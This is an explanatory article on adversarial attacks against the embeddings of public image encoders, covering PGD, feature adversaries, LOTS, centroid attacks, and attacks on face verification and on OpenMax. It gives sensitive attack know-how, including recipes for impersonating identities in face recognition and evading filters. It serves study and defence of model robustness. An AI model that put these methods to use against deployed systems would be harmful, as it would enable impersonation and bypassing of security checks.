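# Adversarial attacks on a model's internal embeddings

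## Encoders, output heads and gradient attacks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model's output wrong, while a person sees little or no difference. Most of the research concerns images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which the image network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint pattern of noise is added. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation.

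In the usual attack on an image model, the attacker measures how wrong the model's output is and changes the pixels to make it more wrong. An embedding attack instead targets the embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more that the model computes from the picture before producing a label. The attacker changes the picture to move this vector away from its original position or toward a chosen region, which requires no access to the layers that produce the label. This matters in practice because many systems share the part that computes the embedding and differ only in those last layers.

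### The two parts of a model

We can write the model as $h(f(x))$. The encoder $f$, which many papers call the backbone, turns the image $x$ into the embedding $f(x)$, also called "features". The output head $h$ turns the embedding into a label, a score or some other answer. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split and lists classification, segmentation (a label for every pixel), depth estimation, retrieval and question answering as the tasks that practitioners now build on public encoders.

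Developers share encoders mostly because training one is expensive. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training the image-and-text model CLIP on 400 million captioned images collected for the purpose. The largest convolutional version took 18 days on 592 graphics processors. Few teams can repeat that, but anyone can download the result. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes reuse as the most common and efficient choice for researchers and engineers. The new owner typically freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and trains only a small head. For detectors of AI-generated images, *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs less hardware, learns from fewer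 examples and copes better with image generators that were absent from the training data.

The owner therefore keeps only a tiny part of the model private. A linear head that sorts a 1,024-number embedding into two classes has 2,050 parameters, while the encoders that produce embeddings of this size in the study by Pulfer and colleagues have about 303 million.

### Projected gradient descent

Papers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, because the attack would be trivial if the attacker could change the image without limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, common in this literature, lets each value move by at most 8 levels. The images within the budget form an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original. This is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant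 to Adversarial Attacks*, call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later work.

Their paper also made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. It requires a loss $L$, a number that measures the model's error. For classification, this is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the true label $y$ a lower probability. PGD works as follows.

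1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The weights stay fixed; the gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
5. Pull back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid colour range, and return to step 2.

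In one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(h(f(x^{t})),\, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the pulling back. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps climbing reaches 108 after four steps; the fifth step takes it to 110 and the projection returns it to 108. A single step of size ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. To reach one particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label in place of $y$ and goes down the gradient. That is a targeted attack; an untargeted one accepts any wrong answer.

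To test how well PGD finds the worst image in the budget, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. Their experiments used handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs, so applying the conjecture to large modern encoders is an extrapolation, but white-box PGD has still become the standard benchmark.

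An embedding attack changes one thing in this procedure. The loss stops at the encoder:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} D(f(x^{t}),\, f(x^{0}))\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^{0}$ is the original image and $D$ is a distance between embeddings. The formula no longer includes the head $h$ or the label. This version, which Arakelyan and colleagues use, pushes the embedding away from its starting point. (With cosine distance, the gradient at the original image is zero because the two embeddings coincide there; a random start avoids this.) A targeted attack replaces $f(x^{0})$ with a point in the target region and reduces the distance. That point can be the embedding of another image or a text, or the average embedding of a class. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, call the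 early examples that imitate another image's embedding "feature adversaries", in contrast to "label adversaries", which only disrupt the classification.

An attack that drops the head can move the embedding a long way without changing the victim's output. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the victim's head outputs "real" whenever the first is positive. Moving the embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 9) leaves the output unchanged, while the much shorter move from (1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) flips it. The loss on $f(x)$ contains no information about which direction changes the victim's output, and much of the research on embedding attacks looks for other ways to supply it.

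### Distance between embeddings

Two measures recur. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). The Euclidean distance from a to b is 5, and from a to c about 1.4, so c is the nearer. By cosine the order is reversed: a and b score exactly 1, a and c only 0.96. If one first scales all vectors to length 1, the disagreement disappears, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(a, b).

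Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of about 0.995, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their mean, (10.5, 10.5), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Pulfer and colleagues found that some public encoders produce embeddings that are not centred on the origin, so they subtract the average embedding of training images before computing the loss.

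### CLIP and classification by text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into a shared embedding space. Each training batch contains N images and their captions. The encoders embed them, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, giving N × N values. The loss rewards high similarity for the N true pairs and low similarity for the rest. It applies cross-entropy both to the choice of caption for each image and to the choice of image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, or about a billion pairings each. According to the overview *Generative Models* (2026), the only supervision is which caption came with which picture. A caption that also suits another image in the batch still counts as a wrong match for that image.

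A model trained like this can classify images without a trained head. The user embeds one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and assigns the image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. In the notation above, the text embeddings are the weights of a linear head, so the text encoder can produce $h$ on demand. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way. CLIP thus matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings per class raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template.

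Small differences in cosine similarity determine these classifications. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, before converting them to probabilities. At the cap, a class whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable.

### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box (everything), black-box (little or nothing, perhaps with the ability to submit queries) and gray-box (anything in between). One of its gray-box examples is an attacker who knows the feature representation, and for embedding attacks this is the case that counts. With a separate level for attackers who cannot even query, the scale looks like this:

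| Level | Victim's encoder | Victim's head | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | unnecessary |
| Gray-box | known | unknown | unnecessary |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | yes |
| No-box | unknown | unknown | no |

In the last two rows, the attacker may use a surrogate, a model whose gradients are available, in place of the victim. The first two rows differ little for CLIP used with text classes, because anyone who has the public encoders and guesses the class names can rebuild the head almost exactly.

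Papers disagree on the lower half of the table. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li and Guo, 2020) uses "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the model, knows nothing about it, has no access to its training set, and has only a few examples from the same domain. By contrast, the "NoBox" attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) knows the family of models the victim belongs to and has a dataset similar to the victim's training data. Musso and colleagues use "true black-box settings" for tests that transfer an attack built on another network to an unknown encoder. *SoK* (2023), a taxonomy of black-box attacks, avoids this confusion by treating query access as a separate dimension. Its no-query attacker might, for example, have only one-way communication with the model, through an indirect victim.

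### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, but papers differ on which inputs they count. Musso and colleagues count only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack. Arakelyan and colleagues divide by all test images, so the model's ordinary mistakes count as successes. They also use the name ASR only for the surrogate and call the same quantity on the victim the transfer success rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the fooling rate as the most popular measure of transfer. This is the share of examples that fooled the surrogate that also fool the victim.

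These methods can give very different results for the same attack. If the victim classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, while the 200 it already got wrong stay wrong, the first method gives 50% (400 of 800) and the second gives 60% (600 of 1,000). If 600 of the images had fooled the surrogate and 450 of these also fool the victim, the fooling rate is 75%. An attack that does nothing scores 0% by the first method and 20% by the second. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attacks share the same goal, whether that is any wrong label or a chosen one.

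Papers also report the AUC for detectors, which give each image a score. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real images score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0 after an attack is worse than guessing, because every fake now scores below every real image.

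An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another. The second model may have the same encoder with a different output head, as in the experiments of Arakelyan and colleagues, or a different encoder, in which case the two embedding spaces may not be similar. In both cases, the transfer rate is an average over examples. Arakelyan and colleagues cite work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen model. This matters to an attacker when each failed attempt has consequences.

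### Attacks with similar names

Some papers use "feature space attack" for a different method. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) encode an image, change the mean and variance of an inner layer's activations, which they treat as the image's style, and decode the result into a new image. The new image may differ from the original by far more than any usual ε and still look natural. Their optimisation also uses the victim model's prediction, while an embedding attack does not.

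An embedding attack adds $\delta$ to the image and computes $h(f(x+\delta))$. Someone who can modify a network's intermediate activations as it runs can instead perturb the embedding directly, computing $h(f(x)+\delta)$. The resulting embedding may not match that of any image within the budget. Xu and colleagues note that an ordinary attacker lacks this access and must find a change to the pixels that has the desired effect on the features.

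A backdoor poisoning attack, as NIST describes it, starts during training. The attacker adds samples with a hidden pattern to the training data and later gives the trained model inputs that contain the pattern. An embedding attack exploits the model without tampering with its training, so in NIST's terms it is an evasion attack, which happens at deployment.

The phrase "without the output head" is ambiguous. It can mean that the attack uses no head, as in the work of Arakelyan and colleagues and Pulfer and colleagues, who compute their loss on the encoder's output. It can also mean that the attacker does not know the victim's head and trains a substitute. Musso and colleagues, for example, train a small head on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and compute the loss on its output. The substitute gives the attacker an estimate of the direction in which the victim's decision changes, which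 the encoder alone does not provide, but training it requires labelled data for the victim's task.

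## Making one image's features match another's

An attacker can use a second image to decide which way to push an embedding, since the encoder alone doesn't provide a direction. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) take a source image and a guide image with quite different content, then change the source slightly until its embedding closely matches the guide's. They call the altered image a feature adversary. A person still sees the source image, but the network's later layers receive features close to the guide's.

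### The optimisation

Let $\phi_k(I)$ be the embedding of image $I$ at layer $k$, with $I_s$ the source and $I_g$ the guide. The attacked image is

$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_{I}\ \lVert \phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I-I_s\rVert_\infty < \delta .$$

Here δ is the perturbation budget, counted in colour levels. Sabour and colleagues set it to 10 out of 255 and found that this value worked for most images and networks with hardly any visible distortion. They raised it only when attacking layers close to the input.

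Their optimiser is L-BFGS-B. PGD chooses each step from the current gradient alone, whereas L-BFGS-B also uses recent changes in the gradient to estimate the curvature of the loss. The final "B" stands for bounds. The optimiser keeps every pixel within δ of its source value, the same box constraint that PGD enforces by projection. The method is slow, but Papernot and colleagues' software library has a faster version that takes a fixed number of gradient steps and lets the user choose the layer.

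How closely the attack can match the guide's features depends heavily on the layer. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a convolutional network of the AlexNet type, which takes in 154,587 numbers per image. Its third convolutional layer has 64,896 outputs, and FC7, the last layer before the class scores, has 4,096. With δ = 10, the attack left on average 12% of the original distance between source and guide at FC7, and 66% at the second convolutional layer. But the attack came closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at an earlier layer with a third fewer outputs, so a smaller layer is not always easier to match.

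Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the embeddings at several depths. The reconstructions from early layers looked like the source, and those from late layers looked like the guide. In almost all cases, the shift from source to guide began at the layer the attack had targeted.

The attacked image nearly always took the guide's label, even though the loss contains no label. On 100 random source and guide pairs from ImageNet, attacked at FC7 of CaffeNet, 95% of the images took the guide's label and none kept the source's. On the other networks, which included GoogLeNet and two versions of AlexNet trained partly or wholly on pictures of scenes, 97% to 100% took the guide's label. The attack works much better than the toy example, where a long move leaves the output unchanged, might suggest, because it copies a whole embedding that the head already assigns to the guide's class.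 The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of the embedding's directions the head uses.

Transfer was weaker, with an average of 54% of the images built on one network also fooling another. The second network usually gave these images a label other than the guide's, and it might have misclassified some of them even without the alterations. Matching the guide's embedding in one network evidently does not produce a match in another, and later guide-image attacks changed the method to improve transfer.

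### Tests of whether the new embedding looks natural

An embedding can receive the guide's label and still lie far from any embedding that a real photograph produces. A defender could look for such outliers, so Sabour and colleagues compared the attacked embeddings with those of ordinary images in several ways.

They first measured distances for more than 20,000 pairs of source and guide images. Even with δ = 5, the attack removed at least a fifth of the distance to the guide in 99.9% of pairs. The attacked image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, closer than any real image of the guide's class. With δ = 10, only 8% of attacked images stayed as close to their source as two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

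Raw distances can mislead when some parts of the space are crowded and others nearly empty, so the researchers also compared neighbours. For each attacked image, they found the three closest training images, leaving out the guide, and compared them with the guide's own three. On CaffeNet the two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two members in 95%. On the five other networks they were identical in 72% to 91%. This is a problem for defences that inspect an input's neighbours, such as the one in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which includes a test against feature adversaries.

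Sabour and colleagues used a tangent-space test to check whether the attacked embedding lies along the surface that natural embeddings form near the guide. Around any real image, embeddings in the 4,096-dimensional space vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers modelled this variation by fitting a probabilistic version of principal component analysis, centred on the guide, to 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours. The model finds the main directions of variation and gives each point a likelihood. They then compared the likelihood of the attacked embedding with those of the other five neighbours and of neighbours 41 to 50. The attacked embeddings fitted the local model well, both at FC7 and at an earlier layer.

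The angular test makes no assumption about a surface. For a point $z$ near the guide $g$, with $k = 15$ reference neighbours $x_i$, it computes

$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(x_i-z)\cdot(x_i-g)}{\lVert x_i-z\rVert\,\lVert x_i-g\rVert}.$$

This is the average cosine between the direction from $z$ to each neighbour and the direction from $g$ to the same neighbour. If the guide is at (0, 0) and two neighbours are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a point at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.99 because the neighbours lie in nearly the same directions from it as from the guide. A point at (5, 5) scores −0.62 because both neighbours lie back toward the origin. The attacked embeddings again scored like ordinary neighbours.

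These two results are less independent of the attack than they look, because both scores are highest at the guide, so any image whose embedding is close enough to the guide's will pass. The results still confirm that the attack gets close enough, and that the remaining gap is not in a direction in which the embeddings of natural images do not vary.

### Comparison with label attacks, and untrained networks

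Sabour and colleagues got different results when they repeated the tests on images made with an earlier label attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. A local model centred on such an image's own nearest neighbour described its embedding poorly. Label attacks also disturb the network less than feature adversaries do, as measured by the share of active (nonzero) units that the source and the attacked image have in common. At FC7 this overlap was 39% for label attacks and 12% for feature adversaries, and at the fifth convolutional layer it was 70% and 33%. A label attack can stop as soon as it crosses a class boundary, while a feature adversary has to reproduce the guide's pattern of activity.

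A common explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are too linear, does not obviously extend to feature adversaries. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that thousands of tiny pixel changes all push the output the same way and add up. If that explained feature adversaries, a linear approximation of the network around the source image should be enough to build them. When Sabour and colleagues tried this, the resulting images were still at least 80% as far from the guide at FC7 as the source image was. The linear explanation may still hold for label attacks.

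They then ran the attack on an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. At FC7 with δ = 10, the remaining distance was 12% when the random weights were orthonormal (a choice that roughly preserves lengths and angles), the same as for the trained network. With ordinary random weights it was 26%. So a network can be vulnerable to the attack without any training, and the researchers suggest that the architecture itself may be responsible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks very probably have, near any given input, another input that flips the sign of the output. But flipping the sign of one number is much less demanding than matching 4,096 numbers at once, and the theorem does not cover feature imitation.

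Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbed images, can nevertheless make the attack much harder. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) repeated the match on two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The standard network behaved like CaffeNet. On the adversarially trained one, PGD could bring the embedding close to the target's only when allowed to make changes far larger than those used in training, and by then the picture had begun to look like the target. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) qualifies this. In its tests, people more easily recognised images generated to probe a network's invariances when the network was adversarially trained, but the advantage shrank as the method altered deeper layers.

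The experiments show that two pictures can be close in a standard network's embedding space without looking alike to a person, but they do not explain why. The attack also failed in some cases. On handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the attack at FC7 often stopped far from the guide. They suspected that fine-tuning had made Euclidean distance at that layer less meaningful, but did not test this.

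### LOTS: any vector as the target

A guide image is only one way to specify a destination. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, accept any vector $t$ as the target, whether or not some image produces it. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis, uses the gradient

$$\eta^{(l)}(x,t)=\nabla_{x}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t-f^{(l)}(x)\rVert^{2}\Big),$$

where $f^{(l)}(x)$ is the embedding at layer $l$. Each iteration divides this gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the most affected pixel moves by one colour level and the others by less, and subtracts it from the image. The program keeps the fractional pixel values for the next step, but rounds a copy to whole levels and checks whether this copy already fools the system. It stops at the first success, or gives up after 500 steps.

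LOTS has no perturbation budget and changes the image as much as the target requires. A success rate alone is therefore not very informative, so Rozsa and colleagues also report PASS, a measure of visual similarity. PASS aligns the original and attacked images, then compares their local structure in greyscale. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

### Systems that compare embeddings

The freedom to choose $t$ is useful in attacks on face recognition. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes identification, which assigns a face to one of many identities, from verification, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face performs verification. Its users are generally not in the encoder's training data, so a classifier over the training identities can't recognize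 them. Developers instead remove the last layer and store an average embedding for each enrolled person, called the gallery template. The system accepts a new picture if its embedding is within a threshold distance of the template.

Such a system has no class score for an attacker to raise, but it also lacks the protection of an unknown head, because LOTS reduces roughly the same distance that the system uses to make its decision. Moving a face toward someone else's template is what Kilany and Mahfouz call impersonation, and moving it away from one's own is obfuscation.

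Rozsa and colleagues compared both kinds of system on one encoder, the VGG Face network, and its 2,622 identities. They built each template from up to 50 test images and set the thresholds so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass. Twelve people, six from the dataset and six from outside it, served as attackers, with one photograph each. Each tried to impersonate every other identity. The results for the six outsiders were as follows, with PASS averaged over them.

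| System attacked | What the attack imitates | Identities reached | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Ideal output for the target identity | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| Classifier | Target's template | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance | Target's template | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance | Target's template | 100% | 0.992 |

The distance-based systems were easier to fool, and the changes were slightly less visible. This is probably because the classifier accepts an impersonation only if the target scores higher than 2,621 other identities, while the other systems require only that the distance fall below a threshold. The 41 to 45 identities that each attacker failed to impersonate on the classifier were largely the same people, who Rozsa and colleagues believe are hard for the network to recognise in the first place. Of the two distance measures, cosine distance gave better recognition accuracy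 but was also easier to attack.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The attack targeted the templates stored in the system, whereas a real impostor would have to approximate them, for instance from photographs found online. It also used the system's own threshold to decide when to stop. A false-accept rate of one in a thousand is lenient with 2,622 templates, since an unaltered stranger would match two or three of them by chance. Rozsa and colleagues expect LOTS to work against stricter thresholds and against systems that transform the embedding again before comparing it, but they leave open whether the changes would remain invisible.

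More recently, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) attacked face recognition with much less information in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. They used only the cosine similarities returned by the face encoder ArcFace, without gradients. Over about 10,000 queries, they built a grey forehead pattern one blurred spot at a time, keeping the spots that most reduced the match with the wearer's identity. The printed patch worked in physical tests and also fooled FaceNet, an encoder that was not used to design it. The attack is obfuscation with a visible patch, so it does not show that a nearly invisible impersonation would transfer as well.

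Image search also compares pictures by the distance between their embeddings. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019), the attacker alters an innocuous "carrier" picture, such as a flower, so that its embedding matches that of a private picture, such as a tower. Searching with the flower should then return the results for the tower without revealing to the search provider what the attacker was looking for. Software that anonymises faces can depend on an identity encoder too, and *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) examines whether perturbing the input can make the output reveal the original identity.

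### The test against OpenMax

An ordinary classifier must assign every image to one of its known classes, even a picture of pure noise. OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, replaces the last layer and adds the option "unknown". It stores the average activation vector of each class's correctly classified training images, and uses an input's distance from these averages to estimate how likely the input is to belong to no known class. Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax corrected or rejected many adversarial images.

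Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked GoogLeNet with and without OpenMax. They targeted the raw class scores, one layer after the embedding, because OpenMax measures its distances there. They altered eight photographs, two synthetic patterns and two images of random noise, trying to get each image classified as nearly every one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in turn. The first kind of target was a vector of extreme scores, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for all others. With this target, the attack succeeded for 99% to 100% of the classes on the ordinary network, but only 64.5% to 91.0% with OpenMax, depending on the image.

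The second kind of target was the class average that OpenMax itself stores. With this target, the attack's success rate against OpenMax rose to between 94.7% and 100%, and a statistical test that combined success and image quality found no significant difference between OpenMax and the ordinary network (p = 0.741). OpenMax had correctly labelled the patterns and the noise unknown before the attack, but afterwards it assigned even these to a known class in about 95% to 98% of attempts. The average consists of scores typical of the class, while the extreme vector's scores are unlike those of any real member, which is the kind of anomaly OpenMax is designed to detect.

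Some of these successes were narrow. OpenMax recognised one image as a stingray with 92.2% certainty, but classified the altered version as a goldfish with only 28.9% certainty, because the attack stops as soon as the target class ranks first. A system that also required high certainty would have rejected the altered image, although the attacker could then run the attack for more steps. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that the mean of several correctly classified examples of a class would work as well as the stored averages.

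## Attacks that know only the victim's encoder

Anyone who downloads a public encoder can compute the embedding of any picture and the gradients needed to change that embedding. The model a company has trained on top of the encoder stays hidden, and an outsider may not know whether it sorts photographs into two classes or a thousand, or estimates how far away objects are. A guide image works well when the attacker knows that it belongs to a class the victim recognises. But several research groups claim that the encoder alone is enough to break whatever its users build on it.

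### The argument from a shared encoder

The claim depends on four premises:

1. The victim keeps the encoder's public weights.
2. The victim decides only from the embedding.
3. A small change to the image can move the embedding far.
4. An embedding that moves far crosses one of the victim's decision boundaries, the surfaces in embedding space where the output changes.

If all four are true, an attacker can prepare the image without access to the head and without querying the victim. *Poster* (2018), a short conference paper on one such attack, describes avoiding queries as a practical advantage because repeated queries can make the provider suspicious.

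Whether the victim keeps the public weights depends on how its owner trained it. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on recovering a network's weights by inducing hardware faults, lists the usual options: train only a new last layer, freeze the early layers and train the later ones, or update every layer. Training only the last layer preserves the encoder exactly. If the owner froze just the early layers, the attacker can compute the loss at the last frozen one. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) describes attackers as looking for a layer up to which the owner changed little or nothing. If the owner updated every layer, it is doubtful that the victim's weights are still close enough to the public ones for the attack to work. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, states that even a fully retrained encoder stays close to the original, but fully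 retrained victims kept 84.5% to 92.4% accuracy under the embedding attack of Pulfer and colleagues.

The attacker also has to know which public encoder the victim uses. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes techniques for linking a deployed model to the public model it came from, so keeping the encoder secret may not be enough to protect the owner.

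The attacker assumes that the victim decides only from the embedding, as in the standard design $h(f(x))$, where the head $h$ uses the output of the encoder $f$. This assumption is false for a system that also uses a second encoder or information outside the picture. Even when it holds, the attacker may not know which part of the encoder's output the head uses. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small squares and produce one vector for each square (the patch tokens) and one for the whole picture (the class token). A head may use either or both, so an attack that disrupts only one of them could leave the vectors the head depends on intact.

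There is good evidence that small changes to an image can move its embedding far. Sabour and colleagues moved image embeddings 88% of the way to the guide's embedding in CaffeNet's last layer before the class scores. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token of a small version of DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. They lowered the cosine similarity between the original and attacked vectors from 1 to −0.8 while changing the pixels by an average of about 2.5 colour levels out of 255. Much more visible edits had little effect on a classifier built on the same encoder, whose accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after strong JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. The embedding moves far because the attacker optimises the change; its size alone would not be enough.

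### When a far move changes the decision

The last premise is not true in general. Suppose the embedding is $z = (2, 1)$ and a linear head has weights $w = (1, -1)$, so the score is $w \cdot z = 2 - 1 = 1$. The victim outputs one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones. Moving the embedding a distance of 2 along (1, 1) takes it to about (3.41, 2.41) and leaves the score at 1. Moving it a distance of 0.8 along (−1, 1) takes it to about (1.43, 1.57) and changes the score to −0.13, which flips the decision.

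In general, a move $m$ changes the score of a linear head by

$$w \cdot m = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the move and the weights. The nearest point on the boundary is at a distance of $|w \cdot z| / \lVert w\rVert$, about 0.71 in the example. An attacker who does not know $w$ cannot choose θ. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a direction picked at random typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any fixed direction, positive or negative. For a 1,024-number embedding that is 1/32. A random move would therefore typically have to be some 32 times as long as the shortest successful one, and half of all random moves would raise the score instead of lowering it.

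If embedding attacks work without access to the head, their direction must be better than random, or a class boundary must be easier to cross. A large number of classes may make crossing easier. A head with 1,000 classes has up to 999 boundaries around each class, and an untargeted attack needs to cross only one of them, while a two-class head has only one boundary. Consistent with this, Musso and colleagues found this kind of attack weaker against detectors of generated images, which have only two classes. The choice of loss can also supply a useful direction, with or without information about the victim's classes.

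### Imitating a member of the target class

Wang and colleagues attacked "student" models, which an owner builds by adapting a public "teacher" model to a new task. The attacker applies the guide-image method to the teacher, using a picture from the target class as the guide, without access to the student. The researchers report highly effective attacks on students whose weights they treated as unknown, and they validated the attacks on widely used teachers.

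These attacks often target face-recognition systems. The system in *Poster* was built on the VGG-Face encoder and recognised 65 celebrities with 98.55% accuracy. High accuracy doesn't show the owner that a system is vulnerable, because it is measured on ordinary photographs and the vulnerability comes from the encoder.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) objects that imitation requires at least one sample from each target class. An attacker who has a photograph of the person they want to impersonate in an authentication system could simply present that photograph. The objection is strong for a system that accepts any picture of the right face, but it matters less when the attacker wants a particular image to be misread, such as one that a content filter would otherwise block.

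The attacker also doesn't need to match one particular embedding. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* recounts the argument that many different embeddings produce the same output because the last layer is linear. In the two-number example, every point on the line $z_1 - z_2 = 1$ receives a score of 1. This helps an attacker who wants to reach a class, because any embedding in a whole region will work.

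### Class centroids in place of a head

A single picture may be a poor example of its class. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, used class centroids instead. They averaged the embeddings of each class's labelled examples to get a centroid $\mu_c$, then measured the distance from the attacked image's embedding to every centroid:

$$d_c = \lVert f(x+\delta) - \mu_c \rVert .$$

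They treated these distances as if they were the class scores from an output head, and used PGD to minimise the cross-entropy for the true class $y$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\log \frac{e^{d_y}}{\sum_c e^{d_c}} .$$

An attacker usually raises the cross-entropy of the true class, but this attack minimises the loss because its scores are distances. A low loss means that the true class's centroid is farther away than the others. Suppose there are two classes, and the embedding starts at distance 1 from the true centroid and 4 from the other. The loss is about 3.05. If the attack changes the distances to 3 and 2, the loss falls to about 0.31, and the embedding is now closer to the wrong centroid.

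The centroids supply the direction that the encoder alone lacks. For two classes $a$ and $b$, the difference between the squared distances is

$$\lVert f-\mu_b\rVert^2 - \lVert f-\mu_a\rVert^2 = 2 f\cdot(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \text{constant},$$

which is a linear head with weights proportional to $\mu_a - \mu_b$. An attacker with labelled examples of the victim's classes can therefore build a rough substitute for the head by taking averages. If the victim's own head separates the classes along similar lines, crossing the substitute's boundary will often cross the real one.

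Abdelkader and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail-sized photographs in ten classes. They compared it with ordinary PGD, which used the surrogate's trained head. The victims' accuracy under each attack, averaged over five runs, was as follows.

| Perturbation budget | Centroid attack | PGD with the surrogate's head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% | 85.75% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% | 67.41% |
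| 4/255 | 37.64% | 35.24% |
| 8/255 | 10.57% | 11.01% |

At the largest budget, both attacks reduce the victim's accuracy nearly to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. PGD is slightly more effective than the centroid attack at 4/255 and slightly less effective at the other budgets. Single trials against two other architectures gave similar results. At 8/255, MobileNetV2 kept 26.35% accuracy under the centroid attack and 29.91% under PGD, while SENet18 kept 23.74% and 22.39%, respectively.

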